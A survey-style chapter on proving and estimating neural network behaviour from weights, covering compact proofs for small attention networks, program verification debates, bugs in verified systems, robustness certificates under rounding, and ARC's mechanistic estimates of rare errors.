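A one-layer attention-only network can also be simple enough to prove things about. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 of these networks, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network trained on fewer than 2.5% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all the sequences.

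Gross and colleagues read the algorithm from the weights and used it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. They call the proofs compact because checking one takes much less computation than running the network on every sequence. Yip and colleagues later applied the same approach to modular addition, and Wu and colleagues applied it to permutations.

### Attending to the largest number

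Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer, layer normalization or biases. It produces its output at the last of the four positions, so the query from the last number determines how the head divides its attention. As in the language models that Elhage and colleagues studied, an analyst can multiply out a QK table of attention scores and an OV table of effects on the logits, but here each table is only 64 by 64. Smaller tables describe the effects of position, and the last number also affects the logits through a direct path.

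Gross and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the QK table. This rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and the singular values give the sizes of the patterns. The largest singular value averaged about 7,800, roughly 620 times the next largest, so a single pattern describes nearly the whole table. The pattern's column is almost constant, so the last number hardly affects where the head attends. The pattern's row rises steadily with the number being attended to.

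Raising a number by one increases its attention score by 1.236 on average. After softmax, this multiplies the number's attention by about 3.4 relative to the others. The head gives the 40 about 98% of its attention in the sequence 40, 37, 20, 5, but only about 53% in the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39.

The OV table shows that the head copies whatever it attends to. Attending to a number raises that number's logit by an average of 21.7 more than the others. The number's own logit gets the largest increase for all numbers above about 6. The exceptions are smaller numbers, and they barely affect accuracy because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of numbers below 7.

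Gross and colleagues found this mechanism by inspecting the tables of one network, then calculated the same statistics for all 151. In an ablation, they set the effect of position on the attention scores to zero. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, which confirms that the order of the numbers hardly matters. The ablation required running the networks, but the proofs do not rely on its result.

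### A program with a guarantee

Each proof has the same design as the verifiers for permutation networks. A program calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and an argument written on paper shows that the bound is valid for any network with this architecture. Because the argument is short and has to be written only once, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They devised 102 proof strategies of this kind.

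The programs keep their bounds valid through worst-case ablation, which sets every unexplained part of the network to the values that would lower accuracy the most, within limits calculated from the weights.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 5, and each of two unexplained parts can change the lead by at most 2. The lead is still at least 1, so the network must be right. If each part could change the lead by up to 3, the program would have to count the sequence as wrong, even if the two changes always cancelled in the real network.

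The proofs have one remaining gap. The argument on paper assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real networks and the programs that analyze them round their numbers. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but leave this to future work.

### Three ways to prove the accuracy

Brute-force evaluation runs the network on every possible sequence. It proves the exact accuracy in about 2⁴⁷ operations and requires no understanding of the mechanism. If the network is run on only half of the sequences and gets them all right, this proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. Without an explanation of the mechanism, the bound can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of sequences checked.

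The cubic proof greatly reduces the number of cases. The network ranks the correct answer above a particular wrong one if the correct answer has the higher logit. Leaving position aside, the difference between the two logits is a weighted average with one term for each number in the sequence. Multiplying this difference by the softmax total, which is always positive, gives a plain sum with the same sign. In this sum, changing one of the middle numbers changes only that number's term.

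For each wrong answer the network could give to the sequence 50, 9, 30, 12, either the 9 or the 30 is more harmful. Replacing both with the more harmful one cannot help the network, so if it is right on 50, 9, 9, 12 and on 50, 30, 30, 12, it must also be right on the original sequence. In general, the program needs to check only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. It allows for position by assuming the worst possible order. The number of cases then grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

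This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, a four-millionth of the number brute force takes, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. It uses very little of the mechanism. Jason Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that the only insight needed at this stage is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The program counts everything else as error and does not use the fact that attention rises with the size of the number.

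Sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they must use more of the mechanism, specifically that numbers well below the largest get little attention. With full attention, a smaller number could typically give a wrong answer a lead of up to about 43, while the largest number usually gives the correct answer a lead of at least 7. But a number one below the largest gets about a third as much attention, which reduces the 43 to about 13. For a number four below, it falls to 0.3. The program can therefore assume the worst about every number far enough below the largest without lowering the proven accuracy much. It counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest, which excluded about 6.9% of sequences in one network.

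The best of the basic sub-cubic proofs takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2% accuracy. Much of the additional loss comes from calculating the worst case of each quantity separately. For example, if A is either 0 or 10 and B always equals −A, their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average part of one quantity into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee falls to 34.9%.

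Some proofs that need less computation guarantee almost no accuracy. One group of them avoids multiplying out the table for the direct path. These proofs calculate the table's main pattern exactly and use singular values to limit the size of the rest. The numbers in this table are small, typically about 2.5, but the limit was so loose that it exceeded the correct answer's lead in nearly every sequence. The guaranteed accuracy was 0.0003%, or about 57 sequences. These are probably sequences in which all four numbers are the same, since the program handles those 64 cases separately.

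Gross and colleagues then bounded the same table by adding up the largest possible differences within each row. This took about the same amount of computation and raised the guaranteed accuracy to 63.3%.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
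| Sub-cubic, direct path bounded by row differences | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, direct path bounded by singular values | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The last two proofs use the same account of the same networks and differ only in their algebra. A vacuous bound can therefore result from a crude proof, which is another reason not to read too much into the 0% bound that Wu and colleagues obtained for the coset account of permutation networks.

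The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much each proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values that a proof must still take directly from the network after using the full account of the network's structure. Brute force treats the network as a list of 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs three 64×64 tables and two small ones for position, or about 2¹⁴ values.

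Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that shortening a proof requires understanding. But unexplained dimensionality does not indicate how strong a proof's guarantee is. The four sub-cubic proofs in the table have about the same unexplained dimensionality, but their guaranteed accuracy ranges from almost nothing to 70.2%.

### When an explanation is worth having

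Nobody needs a compact proof to find out whether the network works on sequences of four numbers. Gross told Filan that running every sequence takes about a minute or a minute and a half, and this gives the exact accuracy. The length of a compact proof also doesn't include the work of finding it. For example, the sub-cubic programs need a list of how far below the largest number the others must be. Gross and colleagues compiled this list with a simple method that takes longer than the brute-force proof, although they expect it could be made much faster.

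Brute force becomes impractical for longer sequences. With 20 numbers there are 2¹²⁰ possible sequences, and checking them all would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. Gross and colleagues estimate that this is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. They trained new networks for longer sequences and applied the same cubic proof. In under two minutes, it guaranteed accuracy of at least 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty.

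A tester could still estimate the accuracy more closely by sampling. Gross and colleagues did this for the networks with 20 inputs and got an average of about 99.5%. The proof adds certainty about particular groups of sequences. Because the program calculates a bound for each group separately, an analyst can reweight the groups to get a bound for a different input distribution. A sample of ordinary sequences gives little information about a distribution made up of rare ones.

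This flexibility is limited because the new distribution may consist mainly of sequences that the proof does not cover. The sub-cubic proofs count a network's answer as wrong whenever another number in the sequence is too close to the largest. For a distribution containing only such sequences, they would guarantee 0% accuracy, even though the networks might get almost all of them right. Similarly, a guarantee of 88.4% does not establish what happens in the other 11.6% of cases, which could include a rare failure like the one in the altered miniature.

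Across all the proofs, those that used more of the mechanism gave lower guarantees. These proofs were also shorter, and shortening a proof usually means discarding information about the network, so the lower guarantees may come from the lost information rather than from using the mechanism. A fairer test is to apply the same proof to different networks. Gross and colleagues did this for sub-cubic proofs that describe the QK table by its main pattern alone. The guarantees tended to be higher for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. For the proof with the clearest trend, the ratio of the first two singular values explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

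Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the mechanism. The proofs did show that the direct path depends very little on the last number, since replacing each row of its table with the average row barely changed the bound. The researchers also found no way to avoid multiplying out the OV table, and suspect that this is partly because they do not understand how the separate matrices produce the copying.

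### How small errors compound

The QK table is the product of four matrices: the embedding of the last number, the query weights, the key weights and the embedding of the number being attended to. To shorten the proofs further, a program has to avoid multiplying these matrices in full. In one network, Gross and colleagues separated the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like random noise. They call the resulting errors structureless because they found no pattern that would explain why the errors stay small.

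When they multiplied the remainders together, the product could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by one changes its score by about 7, so the noise is much too weak to make the head prefer a smaller number. The difficulty is to prove this without doing the multiplication. Cheaper methods gave the following limits:

| Method | Limit on the error | Equivalent change in a number |
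|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the row differences | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | 2,732 | about 400 |

The last limit is useless, since the numbers only go up to 63. A limit of 97 still permits a weak guarantee. The proofs that bound the noise in the QK table one matrix at a time guarantee an average of 31.6%.

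The limits grow so quickly because a worst-case calculation cannot assume that errors cancel. Suppose a program multiplies 32 pairs of numbers and adds the products, and every number is either +1 or −1 at random. The total is typically about 6, because most of the products cancel. A worst-case calculation that does not use the signs has to allow for 32. After three such steps, the typical result is about 180, but the worst case is 32,768.

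Gross told Filan that matrix multiplication itself would be feasible even in large networks. The harder problem is the non-linear steps between the matrices, because considering every way they might interact can take as much computation as running the network on every input. Some of the noise in one computation also comes from parts of the network that are important for other computations, so nobody can simply remove it.

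*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every interaction between the parts of a network, including those that don't help explain its behavior. Proving that something has no structure is often very hard. For instance, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit occurs equally often. ARC therefore works on estimates of average behavior.

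Gross was more optimistic in the podcast, saying that nothing so far looked like a fundamental obstacle. The results for a single layer support ARC's concern, because noise that hardly affects the network ruined some of the proofs. But better algebra raised one guarantee from almost zero to 63.3%, and similar improvements may be possible elsewhere, so the results do not settle the disagreement.

### Larger networks and MLP layers

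The proofs by Yip and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues covered networks with one MLP layer, but had the gaps already described. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a gold standard for judging explanations, but say that extending them to much larger models remains an open problem.

One proposal is to change the network to make proofs about it easier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. Gross described the general idea to Filan as further training that suppresses the noise. A proof about the modified network would not apply to the original, which would be a problem for anyone trying to find out what an existing system does, though not for a developer willing to deploy the modified version.

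Another approach uses existing verification software to search for the explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for vision models. Its algorithms look for a circuit that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous range of inputs, which contains too many inputs to test one at a time. The proof shows only that the circuit matches the network, so the network's answers could still be wrong.

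*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attempts to produce proofs for language models without a researcher having to devise one for each task. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. The proof treats the crosscoder's reconstruction as the explanation and bounds how far the real activations can differ from it. At each layer, the bound is:

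error after the layer ≤ *K* × (error before the layer) + new error from the layer

Here *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If *K* were 3 in every layer and each layer added an error of 1, the limit on the total error would be 1 after the first layer, 4 after the second, 13 after the third and 40 after the fourth. Worst-case errors therefore compound from layer to layer, as they do between the matrices of a single attention head.

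In the MLP layers, interactions between features add new error. If one feature contributes 3 to a hidden unit's input and another contributes −2, the unit's output is ReLU(1) = 1, but applying the ReLU to each feature separately gives 3 + 0 = 3. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each hidden unit and counts the others as error. In a small model (33 million parameters) that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total on average.

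The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the weaker features, which raised the strongest feature's share to 80% but increased the error in reconstructing the activations by about 20%. In one layer, with a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each hidden unit preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The resulting bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

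Even a successful proof of this kind would depend heavily on running the model. Gross told Filan that the proof has to include the crosscoder's features for every text in a dataset, and that finding these features means running the model on each text. The proof would bound the model's performance on that dataset and could measure how much of the model's computation the features explain. Unlike the proofs for the number-finding networks, which cover sequences that nobody has run, it would not cover texts outside the dataset.

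## Program verification and testing in software engineering

Computer scientists have argued for more than fifty years about whether proofs can do what tests cannot, mostly for programs that people write by hand. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The commentary *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the same essay makes an exception for programs with a finite number of possible inputs, where trying every input proves the program correct. This brute-force evaluation is impractical for most software.

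### Proving a three-line program

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) proposed an alternative to testing. He argued that one can in principle deduce everything a program will do from its text, and gave rules for doing so. He wrote claims as P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before the program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards. P and R together form a specification, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do.

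The following program swaps two numbers without using a third variable. The symbol := means "becomes".

1. x := x + y
2. y := x − y
3. x := x − y

The specification is that if x = A and y = B at the start, then x = B and y = A at the end. Hoare's rule for assignments works backward. A statement about x is true after "x := f" if the same statement, with f in place of x, was true before.

- For x = B and y = A to be true after line 3, x − y = B and y = A must be true before it.
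- For those to be true after line 2, x − (x − y) = B and x − y = A must be true before it. The first of these simplifies to y = B.
- For those to be true after line 1, y = B and (x + y) − y = A must be true before it. The second simplifies to x = A.

These are the starting conditions, so the program is correct for every A and B.

Both simplifications assume ordinary arithmetic, and Hoare warned that computer arithmetic is different. He gave the example of a machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. If it replaces every larger result with 3, the program turns the pair 2, 3 into 3, 0, but if its arithmetic wraps around, the program works. Rounding can also break the program, turning the pair 0.1, 10²⁰ into 10²⁰, 0. The proof holds only on machines that satisfy its assumptions about arithmetic. Hoare hoped people would also prove the correctness of the hardware and of the compiler, which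 translates a program into machine instructions, so that only the reliability of the electronics would remain in doubt.

### Two objections to verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was bound to fail. In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read the proof, rework it and use the result. Even then, mistakes can last for years, as when the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map went unnoticed for eleven years. They argued that proofs about programs never go through this process because they are so long and dull that nobody will read them.

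They also denied that proofs about small algorithms would eventually lead to proofs about large systems, since much of a real system consists of patches, error messages and other special cases. They wrote that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program.

In a letter to the editor, Leslie Lamport replied that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had made excellent observations but had set up a false choice between ignoring verification and believing in a naive version of it. Later events also went against their prediction that program verification would fail. Researchers have since verified CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, and seL4, the core of an operating system. A computer checks every step of these proofs, so nobody has to read them in full.

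De Millo and colleagues had a stronger point about specifications. Requirements for a program are informal, so someone has to translate them into a formal specification, and no proof can show that the translation is right. Specifications can also be enormous. The French national railroad's payroll program had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof that a program matches its specification is valuable only if the two were independent. If developers adjust the specification whenever the program fails to match it, their agreement means much less.

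The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is an abstract object, but that a running program is a physical process, whose behavior we can predict only from experience. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, guarantee how a program will perform.

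Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, replied that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics to the world. A proof is about a mathematical model, and its conclusion applies to the real system to the extent that the model fits. He thought models of computers fit unusually well, because people build computers and know how they work. But he accused some of Fetzer's opponents of confusing the model with the machine. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The developers of seL4 still test its speed, its unverified configurations and whether its verified functions do what the developers intended.

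We agree with Barwise and Paulson. Fetzer's point rules out certainty about physical machines, but it does not show how often a verified program will fail, which researchers can investigate.

### Bugs in verified systems

Donald Knuth once warned readers to beware of bugs in a piece of code because he had only proved it correct, not tried it (quoted in University of Washington lecture slides, 2014). In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and runs the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested.

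Six of the bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part that reads the source code. One made a program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a size limit on a number in certain instructions. Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes.

Csmith was designed mainly to test the middle stage of a compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster. It found bugs in this stage in every compiler tested except CompCert, whose developers had proved these rewriting steps correct. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the latest development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation.

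*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during more than eight months of searching three verified systems that coordinate several servers. The table shows where these bugs and CompCert's eight translation bugs were.

| System | Specification or model | Unverified code | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
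| CompCert | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the bugs in unverified code came from wrong assumptions about the network, the disk or the available memory. For example, Verdi crashed if a client's request arrived in several pieces. It could also run out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

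The specification bugs are more worrying for anyone who relies on a proof, because they can let a faulty program pass. IronFleet contains code that prevents a server from executing a request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not cover repeated requests and did not consider this a bug. Both sides understood the proof but disagreed about what it should guarantee.

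The worst tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. If the underlying proof software crashed, this program failed to detect the error message and reported success, even for code that asserted a falsehood. A second bug, a set of incompatible files in the IronFleet download, caused such a crash.

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 such mistakes. Those systems were more complex and had far more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But together with the CompCert results, they are good evidence that verification prevents the errors it covers. The remaining bugs were in the assumptions and the unverified parts.

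Proofs about neural network weights have weak points similar to those of proofs about programs. They need a specification, which is easy to write for a network that finds the largest of four numbers. They also rely on the software that does the calculations, and a bug in such software spoiled the first measurements by Elhage and colleagues. They usually assume exact arithmetic, as the compact proofs did.

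### What neural network verifiers prove

Nobody can write down a formula for which images show a 7, so a verifier can't check an image classifier against one. A common substitute is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer to every input within a given distance of a particular input. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Complete methods can take impractically long on large networks, so many verifiers are designed to be sound but not complete, and they sometimes fail to certify a network at inputs where it is robust.

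One fast method uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the network's outputs can change as the input changes. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes the check:

lead of the top answer > Lipschitz constant × radius

The constant comes from the weights, and the lead comes from running the network once on the input. If the check succeeds for every rival answer, it covers infinitely many nearby inputs on which nobody has run the network.

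Suppose the miniature from the first section accepted any real numbers. On the input 7, 4, "fell" leads "rose" by 3. Moving the input changes this lead by at most 1.41 times the distance moved (1.41 is the Lipschitz constant), so the answer stays the same within a radius of 2.12. In the altered miniature, the extra unit makes the lead change about 999 times as fast as the input when the first number is above 998. The Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest slope anywhere, so the certified radius around 7, 4 falls to 0.003, although the network behaves the same there as before. The large constant is a sign that the weights may contain something unusual, but the certificate for 7, 4 does not show the wrong answers at 999.

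The method takes milliseconds per input, and Murray cites recent work that applies it to models with billions of parameters. Murray's own certifier covered all 500,000 test cases of a physics dataset. But the guarantees are narrow. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1, the standard radius is 0.3, which allows a change of 0.3 to one pixel or about 0.01 to each of the 784 pixels. A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Each certificate extends a single behavioral test to nearby inputs, and someone still has to choose which inputs to test.

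### Certificates that fail because of rounding

Computers often run neural networks in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, but most verifiers prove properties of the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find inputs for which a verifier's robustness claims were false. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behavior depends on the hardware and software that run them, and found that every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

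Murray tested a certifier that seemed especially trustworthy because its developers had formally verified it and it did its own calculations exactly. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that violated its certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search of the certified test images at the standard radii found no failures.

Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST network to add a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two steps cancel almost perfectly. In single precision, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.4 and subtracting it again gives 0.375. Errors like this build up across the layer and can change the network's answer.

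The alteration lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, but for 24 of these Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. After the same alteration, Murray found such counterexamples for 204 certified images on a network that classifies clothing and 370 on one that classifies photographs of objects and animals, and the search could have missed others.

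These failures show that the certifier cannot distinguish a safe network from one that rounding has made unsafe. They required someone to tamper with the weights, so they do not show that ordinary certificates are unreliable in practice. To fix the problem, Murray calculates the largest possible effect of rounding and requires the top answer to lead by that much more. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It lost few valid certificates except on the photograph network, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks when they ran in single precision.

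A computer has checked the proof behind Murray's method, except for some standard facts about matrices that the proof assumes. A separate Python program issues the certificates, and nobody has verified it. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs at this kind of boundary between verified and unverified parts.

### Why weights are harder to verify than programs

Programmers choose the structure of their code and can usually explain what each part is for. The developers of CompCert wrote its optimizations together with the proofs, so they could state the conditions that made each step safe. Training produces weights without an explanation. An analyst has to discover the algorithm before using it in a proof, and may find that many networks depart from it, as Wu and colleagues did with permutation networks.

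Software sometimes has this problem too. De Millo and colleagues mention numerical methods that engineers used to build airplanes and drill oil wells, although nobody knew why the methods worked. The Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm outperformed an older version for years before anyone could prove it was better. Engineers trusted such methods because of their long record of success, which is behavioral evidence.

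It is also harder to write a specification that is independent of the program. The number-finding networks were trained to output the largest number, so the researchers had that specification before they looked at the weights. Suppose an analyst instead worked out what a part of a language model does and then proved that the weights match this description. The proof could be valid, but it would not show that the behavior is what anyone wanted. That would require a separate statement of the desired behavior, and it is far from clear how to write one for a goal such as honesty.

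## Unexplained error and rare behavior

When researchers have no specification to prove, they often judge an account by how much of a network's average performance it explains. An account that explains 99.9% of that performance can still omit the behavior that matters most, because behavior that occurs on one input in a million hardly changes the average.

Suppose a language model has an average loss of 2, and guessing at random gives a loss of 10. An analyst builds a simplified model that follows their account exactly, and its loss is 2.008. The account explains 7.992 of the 8 points of improvement over guessing, or 99.9%. Now suppose the original model does something harmful on one input in a million, and the simplified model's loss on each of those inputs is 10 points higher than the original's. This adds 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001 to the simplified model's average loss. The total unexplained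 loss of 0.008 is 800 times as large. If the analyst discovered the harmful behavior and added it to the account, the explained share would rise only from 99.9% to 99.9001%.

Similarly, an account of the altered miniature from the first section that leaves out the extra unit still predicts about 99.9% of its answers.

Random testing does not help much either. A tester needs about 3 million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behavior at least once. A system that answers a billion requests a day would show that behavior in about 1,000 of them.

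### Is the remainder only noise?

Small networks give mixed evidence on whether the unexplained part of a network is mostly harmless noise. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies from their network's logits, the loss went down. But in the networks that Swaroop trained on corrupted answers, the part left over after removing the main waves caused nearly all the wrong answers.

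For language models, most of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions always differ somewhat from the real activations. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as random errors of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then compared reconstruction errors with random errors that better matched the statistics of real activations, and the reconstruction errors no longer appeared to have an unusually large effect.

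In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found a different kind of structure in the error. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also tended to struggle with the same texts as smaller ones.

The errors therefore have structure, but that alone does not make them dangerous. These experiments averaged over ordinary text, so they could not show whether the errors include a rare behavior. To find that out, an analyst needs a way to estimate how often a particular behavior occurs.

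### Deducing an error rate from ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate of a network's average behavior "mechanistic" if it is derived from the network's structure rather than generalized from sampled runs. Unlike a compact proof, a mechanistic estimate comes with no guarantee, so it can be made without assuming the worst about every unexplained part of the network.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, released as test cases for people who hope to understand networks completely. ARC has focused most on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update the same hidden units after each. The smallest has two hidden units and ten weights. It reads only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

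ARC used its analysis to build a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. Here is how it works on the input 2, 5.

1. The input weights, +1 and −1, turn the first number into 2 and −2. The ReLU changes these to 2 and 0.
2. Each unit combines these values with the second number. The first unit computes −2 + 0 + 5 = 3. The second computes 2 − 0 − 5 = −3, which the ReLU changes to 0.
3. The logit for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which is 3. The logit for the second position is −3. The network picks the first position, where the 2 is.

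For any numbers *a* and *b*, the two units end up with the values ReLU(*b* − *a*) and ReLU(*a* − *b*), the same pair as in the miniature.

The trained network only approximates this. The difference between its two logits is *pa* − *qb*, where *p* and *q* are positive. Because the network has no biases, *p* and *q* depend only on the direction of (*a*, *b*) from the origin, and they change at the borders between six sectors. The weights ensure the right answer in four sectors. The other two contain the line *a* = *b*. In those two sectors, *p* and *q* should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer slightly to one side of the line and gets the pairs in between wrong.

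These pairs form two wedges, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. ARC draws both numbers from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely. The error rate is therefore the wedges' combined width, about 1/2,048 of a radian, divided by the 2π radians in a full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC measured a rate very close to this when it ran the network.

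A handful of operations on the weights is enough to calculate how often the mistakes occur and where. Estimating their frequency as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

### Counting coincidences

ARC also wanted to know when an explanation is complete. Its answer, surprise accounting, measures coincidences in bits. A fact that had a 1 in 2 chance of being true adds one bit of surprise, and one that had a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. The explanation of the ten-weight network relies on these facts:

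| Fact checked in the weights | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of *p* and *q* is larger in four sectors | 4 bits |
| *p* and *q* nearly equal in the other two sectors | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

Once these facts are known, the network's accuracy is no longer surprising, but the facts could still be an unexplained coincidence. ARC therefore compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, both measured in bits. If the surprise is no greater, training accounts for all of it, and ARC considers the network fully understood. ARC finds this plausible here, since training probably had to make *p* and *q* nearly equal to reach such high accuracy.

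Checking every sector is close to brute force. The number of sectors grows exponentially with the network's depth, so in deeper networks such a check would soon involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain, and by this standard it would no longer count as understanding.

The standard depends on a rough judgment of how much selection took place, and it applies to one chosen quantity, here accuracy. An analyst worried about a rare harmful behavior would instead have to estimate how often that behavior occurs.

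### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network ARC studied takes three numbers as input, has four hidden units and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every sector would already be too crude, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. The estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the smaller one. ARC again built an improved version by hand, which is 99.99% accurate.

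The third network has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and it takes ten numbers as input. Its accuracy is 95.3%, and ARC does not fully understand the network.

Part of the mechanism is clear from the weights. Two hidden units together store the largest number so far. After the numbers 3 and 5, the first unit holds about 3, the largest number before the latest one, and the second holds about 2, the amount by which 5 exceeds it. If a 4 comes next, the first unit becomes 3 + 2 = 5 and the second becomes ReLU(4 − 3 − 2) = 0.

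Three more units build on this pair. Two of them compute the largest number with one recent position left out, then subtract the latest number. If the omitted position holds the largest number, the largest remaining number is the second-largest overall. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden units that leaves out each of the ten positions in turn and is 99% accurate.

But the handmade network differs from the trained one, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to it. Eleven of the 16 units remain unexplained, and most of those have dense connections. The descriptions of the other five are approximate, and ARC did not work out how their errors affect the network's answers. ARC could not deduce the network's 95.3% accuracy from the weights or identify which sequences make up the other 4.7%.

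ARC therefore posed the challenge of estimating this network's accuracy mechanistically, with an average squared error no larger than sampling achieves with the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered copies. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough. Nobody appears to have published a solution by early December 2026. People have posted partial accounts online, but they rely on patterns they found in recorded activations and have not yet deduced from the weights.

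### The matching sampling principle

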